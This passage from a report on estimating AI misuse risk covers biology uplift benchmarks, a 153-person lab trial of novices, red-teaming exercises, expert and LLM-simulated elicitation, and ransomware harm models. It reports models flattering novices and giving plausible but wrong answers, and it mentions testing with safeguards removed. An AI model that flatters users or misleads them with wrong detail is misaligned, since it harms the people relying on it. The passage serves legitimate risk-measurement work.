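| Controlled trial | Compare people who have the model with similar people who don't | The chance of success at a step with and without the model, and the time it takes |

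Only the controlled trial measures both *p₀*, the chance of success without the model, and *p₁*, the chance with it.

Automated tests are easy to repeat whenever a new model appears. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The leading model at the time scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' score. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that newer models score between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists.

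A developer could once argue that its model posed little risk because it did worse than experts on such tests. METR (2026), in an account of a laboratory trial it helped to run, points out that models now beat experts on most of them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although the hardest ones still distinguish between models. Even a perfect score would not show whether a person could use the model's answers.

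Red-teaming exercises use human testers, but usually without a comparison group. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes exercises in which Google and Anthropic had experts try to get a model's help with biological threats. It reports that models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and judging strategy badly. These findings help an analyst decide what to investigate, but they don't provide an uplift figure, because a virologist who writes a good plan with a model might have written one without it. Zhang, who proposed the grid of attacker attributes described earlier, adds that the results depend on who the testers are and what resources they have.

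### How a trial works

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. Nearly all of these studies were randomised controlled trials, the design that medical researchers use to test drugs. Such a trial involves eight main choices:

1. **Participants.** Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they look for people with similar abilities, such as students who stand in for a beginner.
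2. **Random assignment.** Chance decides who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest AI users might pick the model and do better for other reasons.
3. **Comparison tools.** The control group usually has the internet but no AI. These tools set the baseline, so the researchers also have to block the AI summaries that search engines now show.
4. **Training.** An introduction to AI tools reduces differences in skill. If both groups get it before the assignment, the trial measures the effect of access to the model alone.
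5. **Safeguards.** With safeguards on, the trial measures what the public product offers an attacker. With safeguards off, it measures what he could do if he got past them.
6. **Task.** The task stands for one or more steps of a pathway. For our invoice fraudster, volunteers might write payment requests to clerks who had agreed to take part.
7. **Outcome.** The researchers define success in advance, and people who don't know which group a participant belongs to judge the results.
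8. **Analysis.** The researchers compare the groups as chance formed them, dropouts included, and register their plan before they see the results.

Participants in an uplift experiment know whether they are using a chatbot, unlike patients in a drug trial, who may not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Their expectations of AI can therefore affect how they work. Paskov and colleagues note that this problem isn't fully solved by hiding which group each participant was in from the people who judge the results.

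Researchers can treat such expectations either as a distortion to remove or as a normal part of using AI, and they should state which they chose.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

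Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus, with a benign virus as the product. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a goal for each task and unlimited attempts, but no instructions. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

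The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
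| A typical task, estimated afterwards | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. It did better on cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (*P* = 0.059). The difference was significant among regular attenders (*P* = 0.025), but that result is weaker evidence than it looks, because access to AI could itself affect who kept attending, and cell culture was one of several tasks the team tested.

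AI users also completed cell culture about six days sooner. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. The models apparently helped people start the tasks and get further, but had no clear effect on how many finished.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any improvement is 85.5%. The range for the core tasks also ends at 2.62, but it is for a different measure.

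The statistical model's direct estimate of the ratio for the whole sequence of three core tasks was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 to each task would give 1.42³ ≈ 2.9, but this would be a mistake because the 1.42 is the same model's prediction for new people and a new task, not an estimate for each of these three tasks.

### What nine successes can establish

Only nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect. If AI raised a novice's true chance of completing them from 4% to 9%, the AI group would still have no more successes than the internet group in about one out of eight trials of this size.

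The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, a trial with 90% power needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* ≈ 8.6 × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The formula gives 72 people per group for these rates, close to the 75 they calculated. But the tasks were much harder than pilots and expert advice had suggested. The trial would have needed about 350 people per group to detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The team calculates that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

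The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. At the planned rate of 40.4%, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. METR says the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

The study also measured a baseline that experts had previously disagreed about, but this baseline covers only part of a pathway. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. In a threat model, their success rates apply only to an attacker who already has the materials and a laboratory.

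The results also apply only to the models available at the time. GPT-5 came out late in the trial, and participants had it for only about the last two weeks. Participants often failed because a model gave them a plausible but wrong answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less prone to one important kind of these errors. If so, an obstacle that held back the AI group in 2025 may now be smaller, though the trial can't show by how much. Active Site has scheduled a follow-up for 2026.

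### Why written tests give larger effects

A study led by the American company Scale AI found a much larger effect on tasks people can do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group.

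The figure of 4.16 mentioned earlier is a ratio of odds, where odds are successes divided by failures. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Only ten people did the written tasks, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one coding task each. AI users beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

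On the remaining set, AI users scored 0.53 and the internet group 0.58. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key published paper for this task, and they suspect this removed much of the advantage of AI, because nobody had to search for the information. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result.

Several things could explain why written tests show more uplift than laboratory work. A participant in a written test can copy the model's answer and may score well without understanding it, whereas a participant in a laboratory has to carry it out, and a mistake can set the work back by days. Novices often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Some manual skills may also be easier to learn by watching, since both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The scoring differs too, because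 the laboratory trial's main outcome required success at three tasks. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies.

Other researchers doubt that practical skill is such a barrier. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They think that safety assessments overstate the importance of *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Their evidence is that models gave accurate guidance for recovering a known virus. This is evidence of the models' capability, but it doesn't establish how many people could follow the guidance or could have managed without it. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected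 cell culture to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it.

### Developers' own trials

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 100 participants with planning tasks related to biological threats. Chan and colleagues report at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. Both studies tested models that are now outdated.

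Later trials found more uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

More recently, Anthropic found that its Opus and Mythos models helped biologists with PhDs work much faster and write better protocols than biologists who had only the internet. But every protocol still contained errors that would make a real experiment fail, Hindustan Times reports. An analyst who treated the better protocols as a higher chance of success in a threat model would overstate the uplift. Putting the uplift at zero would also be wrong, because an expert could correct some of the errors after a failed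 experiment and still save time.

Outsiders often can't judge uplift trials. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for what these reports should disclose. According to Transformer, Anthropic itself wrote of Opus 4.6 that it wasn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world.

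### Hackers with AI, and AI alone

Much of the evidence on human uplift concerns biology. In hacking, Schachner's case study *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used AI agents on exercises from a national competition. The student explored many strategies and spent little time on each. This shows how a beginner works with agents, but it can't measure uplift because the study didn't include a similar beginner working without them. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cyber study with several stand-in attackers, and worried that its practice networks might not be realistic enough.

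Figures for what models can do alone are clearer. "The Last Ones", the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step test, is a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. The uplift implied by the model's success rate depends on the attacker. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 60% of the time on its own. The table gives invented figures for three people who use it.

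| Attacker | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who lets the model work | 0% | 60% | 60 points |
| Beginner who keeps interfering | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| Professional | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

A model's own success rate on a task is a fair estimate of the uplift it gives a beginner who could never carry out the attack alone and leaves the work to the model. Such a beginner is realistic, because models in Scale AI's study often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. The same rate greatly overestimates the uplift for a professional.

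A cyber range also covers only part of an attack pathway. "The Last Ones" leaves out breaking in and avoiding detection, and a real attacker may have to get past the model's safeguards.

### Objections and remedies

Larger trials would address the problem of small samples, but finding staff for them is a bigger obstacle than money. METR puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million, between its figures for two leading biology benchmarks. The trial also took four people more than a year. Researchers can learn more from each participant by recording progress at every step, as Hong and colleagues did. This only partly makes up for a small sample, because an attacker who gets stuck at the last step may do no harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for studying in detail how different people work with AI, but accepts that a large study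 is more likely to capture the important interactions.

Student volunteers are a poor match for attackers, who may be more determined but also have to work in secret, so it isn't obvious which way the mismatch biases the results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says a representative sample is probably impossible, and recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow. Researchers can also recruit people who match a particular attacker profile. This is hardest for expert teams, because their time is scarce and success at original research is difficult to define. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

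Short duration is another weakness. Participants in the laboratory trial had at most 39 × 4 = 156 hours, while a patient attacker could take many months. In longer trials, however, developers may update a model without telling the researchers, and the control group has more opportunities to use AI in secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, but a fifth of the control group uses it anyway. The control group then succeeds 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% of the time, and the measured ratio of success rates is about 2.1 instead of 3.

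Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest that developers keep a fixed version of the model available throughout a study. They also suggest addressing cheating with restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty for participants who admit to breaking the rules. Four people in the laboratory trial's internet group reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

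Participants may also use the models badly. On one benchmark in Scale AI's study, the best model scored 60.5% alone, but novices with AI scored 42.2%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that most of the specialists consulted wanted participants in tests of a model's maximum capability to have AI training or experience. But more practice may not be enough, because heavier AI users in the laboratory trial were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. That comparison isn't conclusive, since people may ask for more help when they are struggling.

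How much training participants should get in using the model depends on what the researchers want to know. A trial with ordinary users measures how much a model helps them today. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what those users could do with it in a few years, after they have learned to use it better.

New models also come out faster than researchers can test them. Four appeared while the laboratory trial was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and relying on automated tests for the models released in between. If a trial then finds substantial uplift, the developer can tighten its safeguards, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

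## Turning evidence into probabilities with expert judgement

The laboratory trial measured how often novices completed three tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. A threat model also needs the chance that an attack succeeds in a given year, which no experiment measures directly. That chance depends on how many people try, how often they try and what obstacles they face. Uplift trials can't recruit foreign intelligence services or test models that don't exist yet. Past attacks are only a partial guide because, as Murray and colleagues point out, attackers publish very little and usually reveal only their successes.

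Analysts therefore ask specialists to estimate the missing numbers through a structured procedure called *expert elicitation*. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons independently, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

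### Two private estimates

For its cyber models, SaferAI used a modified Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Murray and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts discuss their estimates and reasons as a group.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The analysts combine the second estimates.

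An expert gives four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Experts choose their own confidence level because people asked for a range at a set level, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow.

Suppose three experts estimate how often clerks would believe the invoice fraudster's emails if he used a new model. All the figures are invented.

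| Expert | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | Best guess after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 45% | 80% | 35% |
| B | 35% | 40% | 45% | 90% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 65% | 80% | 60% | 45% |

In the discussion, C turns out to have been imagining a large company whose clerks have never met the chief executive, while A and B had a small firm in mind. Once they agree on which firm to assume, C lowers the estimate, and the average falls from 45% to 40%. The second estimate is private so that C can also keep the original answer without having to defend it to the others.

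Averaging experts' best guesses is the simplest way to combine them, but it can mislead because a best guess is usually the value that seems most likely, which can be well below the mean. For quantities such as financial losses, SaferAI fits a curve whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are its lower and upper limits and *m* is the best guess. If a loss is most likely to be $200,000 but could be anything from $100,000 to $1.5 million, the mean is $400,000, twice the best guess.

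The result also depends on whether analysts combine the experts' estimates before or after multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 20% chance of success and a pessimist gives each 80%. Averaging first gives 50% for each step, or 25% for both together. Multiplying first gives 4% for the optimist and 64% for the pessimist, an average of 34%. SaferAI multiplies first, which accounts for the fact that an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

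### From hacking exercises to a gang's chances

SaferAI wanted estimates that it could reuse when new AI models came out, so it asked experts about a model's abilities rather than a particular product. Its questions took this form: if this is the hardest task a model can solve, how likely is a criminal gang with full access to the model to develop the malware it needs? A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The team encouraged the experts to consider what else such a model could do, since a gang's work rarely looks like a hacking exercise.

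The tasks came from Cybench and BountyBench, five from each, and ranged from easy to hard. The team ranked Cybench's tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check part of the result. Each factor in the risk model depends on a single benchmark, generally BountyBench for factors that involve exploiting real systems and Cybench for those that involve cryptography or creative use of tools.

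The experts' answers map benchmark scores to risk factors. If experts put the gang's chance at 30% with a model that can solve the second task and 50% with one that can solve the third (invented figures), an analyst can use 40% for a model halfway between the two. A developer can then update the estimate as soon as it has run the benchmark on a new model, without consulting the experts again.

The mapping assumes that every model masters the tasks in the same order, which isn't always true. Once a model can solve all the tasks, its score can't rise any further, so the estimated risk stays the same however much better the next model is.

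### What nine experts disagreed about

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small enterprises by an OC3 group. The scenario had ten factors to estimate, each at five levels of difficulty, so every expert made 50 estimates per round and gave a range and a written reason for each. To limit the work, the team left out any probability that was already 85% or higher without AI. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, ran an online workshop between the two rounds.

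The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the baseline chance of a step is 60%, no expert can multiply it by more than 1.67, whereas the number of attackers could grow tenfold. But the experts may also have been unsure how a model that solves the hardest tasks would affect crime.

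Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Someone who disagrees with eight colleagues has some reason to be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the best guess's distance from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts tended to widen their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did.

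This correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. An expert may also have a low score for a good reason. For example, someone who has negotiated with ransomware gangs might be rightly confident in an unusual estimate of the ransom.

Some answers were clearly odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same value for all five tasks. Checking for such answers takes little effort, and analysts should do it before the second round so that experts can correct mistakes.

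The baseline came from incident data and case studies, and outside experts reviewed it. This creates a risk of *anchoring*, where reviewers stay close to the numbers they are shown. To test for this, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person, and he might have accepted smaller errors.

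### AI models as stand-ins for experts

SaferAI had nine scenarios, and the experts spent up to a month working part-time on one of them. For the other eight, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. The team wrote five expert profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and had the model answer as each one. A human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

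In the ransomware scenario, where simulated and human experts could be compared directly, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

Such differences compound along an attack chain, so estimates 6% too low at each of six steps would make the overall chance of success 31% too low. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the human figure, their product would be one eighth of the human product. In SaferAI's comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places more than ten times as large.

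The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which is inconsistent because the instructions said that a model able to solve the harder task could solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have judged each task's relevance to the attack instead of the overall ability it implied. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have nudged them towards estimates that rose steadily with task difficulty.

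The simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right. All five answers came from one model, with the same training data and the same blind spots. A standard formula shows how little the extra answers add. If *n* estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

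*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. Suppose the correlation is 0.9. Five simulated experts are then worth about 1.09 independent ones, and fifty are worth 1.11. Human experts read the same reports and share some errors too, but with a correlation of 0.3, nine of them would be worth about 2.6.

Using models from several developers would help, though perhaps not much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares many models' answers to one contested question with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Nobody knows the right answer, so the narrow range can't show that the models are better informed. An analyst who used the models' range as a measure of uncertainty would be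 far more confident than the researchers are as a group.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panels also relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging, and without the names their estimates were useless on two of the three benchmarks. Such knowledge about criminal gangs is much harder to get.

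Simulated panels are still useful for finding faults in a study. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, their panels' estimates differed systematically from the human panel's. They read the written reasons and found an ambiguity in the question, and after they reworded it the estimates became consistent. Rerunning a human panel to check this would have taken weeks.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes showing human panellists the estimates and reasons of simulated experts. Doing this only after the panellists have made their first private estimates would be sensible, because the simulated answers could otherwise anchor theirs. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling considered human specialists the most valid source but a scarce one, and skilled forecasters a partial substitute.

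### Forecasting a human-caused epidemic

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about biological risk. The institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, calls it the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

The participants first estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how this chance would change if AI reached a certain ability or if certain safeguards were in place. There were thirteen scenarios for AI abilities alone.

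| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of genetic material orders | 0.4% |

With the safeguards, the median is close to its starting value, but the experts were asked to assume strong measures. Developers would keep frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders.

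The first condition has already been met. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This does not necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts may have pictured an AI system that was good at many other things by the time it passed the test. If they learned that a model had passed so early, they could reasonably decide that the test is a weaker guide to real attacks than they had thought.

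### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
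| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Across the two sets of forecasts, people underestimated how quickly models would improve at written tests and overestimated how much models would help beginners with laboratory work. An expert who estimates an attacker's success rate directly from a model's test score could make both mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

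Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those from the 2025 study.

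Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. The increase may be smaller than the uplift because the definition includes accidents, such as a leak from a research laboratory, which would not become more likely if novices had better help. If accidents account for 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3%, the remaining 0.1 points would have to rise to 0.5, which is a fivefold increase. A threat model for misuse needs to separate accidents from misuse, but the published medians combine them.

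The forecasters expected slow progress in repeat trials. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Active Site's planned follow-up should provide an early check on these forecasts.

### Whom to ask, and how to check them

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the trial, even though they know more about laboratory work than superforecasters do. Perhaps people who do these tasks routinely find it hard to imagine how a beginner fails. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

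The choice of experts can also affect the risk estimate. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's earlier forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. In the 2025 study, the two groups gave similar answers. Recruitment could matter too, because the institute found some of its experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity and at think tanks in the field, and people who choose such work may be more worried than other biologists. It makes sense to recruit both specialists and forecasters, and to publish their answers separately.

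Ideally, analysts would give more weight to forecasters who are *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check this directly for rare disasters. If the yearly risk of an epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of a century without one would be 74% (0.997¹⁰⁰). If the yearly risk were 1.5%, the chance would still be 22%, so a century without an epidemic would not settle which estimate was right.

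Forecasts of trials and test results can be checked much sooner. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best. These forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, somewhat lower than the whole group's. This is useful evidence, but skill at predicting what students will do in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting whether a terrorist group will try to start an epidemic.

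### Behind the median

In the first survey, the trial's forecasters gave a median risk of 0.3%, but their answers varied widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less (at most one outbreak in 20,000 years), while another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more (at least one in a century). The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's answers. They may have learned from the evidence, or some may have moved towards the group.

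Medians are popular because one extreme answer can't distort them, but extreme answers matter when estimating expected harm. Suppose five forecasters put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%. If the outbreak would kill 100,000 people, the median implies 300 expected deaths a year and the mean about 2,300. Almost all the difference comes from the forecaster who said 10%. Before choosing either figure, an analyst should find out why that forecaster is so worried and whether the others have a good response to those reasons.

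## Calculating expected harm with and without AI

Once analysts have an estimate for each part of an attack, they can combine the estimates into the harm the attack would cause in an average year:

*expected yearly harm* = *actors* × *attempts per actor* × *probability of success* × *damage per success*

Analysts calculate expected harm once for the baseline and once with the AI system, and the difference is the marginal risk. As an invented example, suppose 100 gangs each attack five companies a year with ransomware, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. An AI model then draws in more gangs, lets each gang attack more companies, and makes the attacks more successful and slightly more damaging.

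| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 21% |
| Attempts per gang | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 38% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Yearly harm | $2.0 million | $6.9 million | 3.4 | 100% |

Without AI, the gangs make 500 attempts a year and 10 succeed. With AI, they make 1,040 attempts and about 31 succeed. No factor grows by more than 60%, but expected harm more than triples because the factors are multiplied together. The marginal risk is about $4.9 million a year.

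The number of attempts and the chance of success must refer to the same unit. Murray and colleagues ran into this problem with phishing campaigns, in which criminals email hundreds or thousands of people. If an analyst counted a campaign of 1,000 emails as one attempt but used the success rate of a single email, the estimated harm could be 1,000 times too low.

### Dividing the increase among the factors

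The amount each factor adds depends on the order in which the factors change, so the last column of the table can't come from simple subtraction. Going from 100 gangs to 130 adds $0.6 million if nothing else has changed, but $1.6 million if the other three factors have already risen.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order. Four factors have 24 orders, but logarithms make the calculation short because they turn multiplication into addition:

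ln 1.3 + ln 1.6 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.1 = 0.262 + 0.470 + 0.405 + 0.095 ≈ 1.23

On this scale a factor adds the same amount whatever order the factors are changed in, so its Shapley value, which is an average over those orders, is the logarithm of its own ratio. Dividing each logarithm by the total gives shares of 21%, 38%, 33% and 8%. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values to attribute risk in SaferAI's nine cyber models, and they confirm that the calculation reduces to this form.

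Some of their factors fall when attackers use AI, which makes the logarithm negative, so they divide by the sum of the absolute values. If AI doubled the number of attempts and halved the chance of success, the two factors would get +50% and −50%, although the harm would stay the same. The percentages show each factor's relative contribution to a change, so an analyst still needs the overall ratio to know whether the change is large.

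Murray and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of uplift:

- **Efficacy uplift** is the ratio of the chances of success with and without AI, or 1.5 in the example.
- **Volume uplift** is the ratio of the total numbers of attempts, or 1.3 × 1.6 = 2.08.
- **Target uplift** is the extent to which AI lets attackers take on larger, richer or better-defended victims.

Target uplift has no formula, so the team compares its paired scenarios for small and large targets.

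### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Estimates such as 130 gangs using the model are uncertain, so SaferAI fits a curve to each expert's range and best guess. For probabilities, it uses a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs, it uses a *PERT distribution*, a version of the beta distribution with a lower and an upper limit and a peak at the expert's best guess.

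Curves can't be multiplied as easily as single numbers, so the team uses *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. It then repeats this many times. Here are three draws from two invented experts:

| Draw | Expert | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
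|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 110 | 6 | 2% | $150,000 | $2.0 million |
| 2 | B | 160 | 10 | 5% | $300,000 | $24.0 million |
| 3 | A | 120 | 7 | 2.5% | $200,000 | $4.2 million |

Taking all the values in each draw from a single expert keeps a pessimistic expert's estimates together. After thousands of draws, the analyst can count how often the harm exceeds a given sum.

The mean of these three draws is $10.1 million, more than twice the middle value, because of the second draw. A distribution with a few very large values has a *heavy tail*, and its mean can be higher than most of its values. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario for small companies, for example, the human experts' mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

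The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about average annual harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. If everyone agreed that an attack had a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage, every draw would give an expected annual damage of $10 million. The distribution would have no spread, although the damage in any real year would be either nothing or $1 billion. Murray and colleagues give the example that such a model could support 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which is different from a 90% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year.

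### What SaferAI's nine models found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was *saturation*, where an AI model can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

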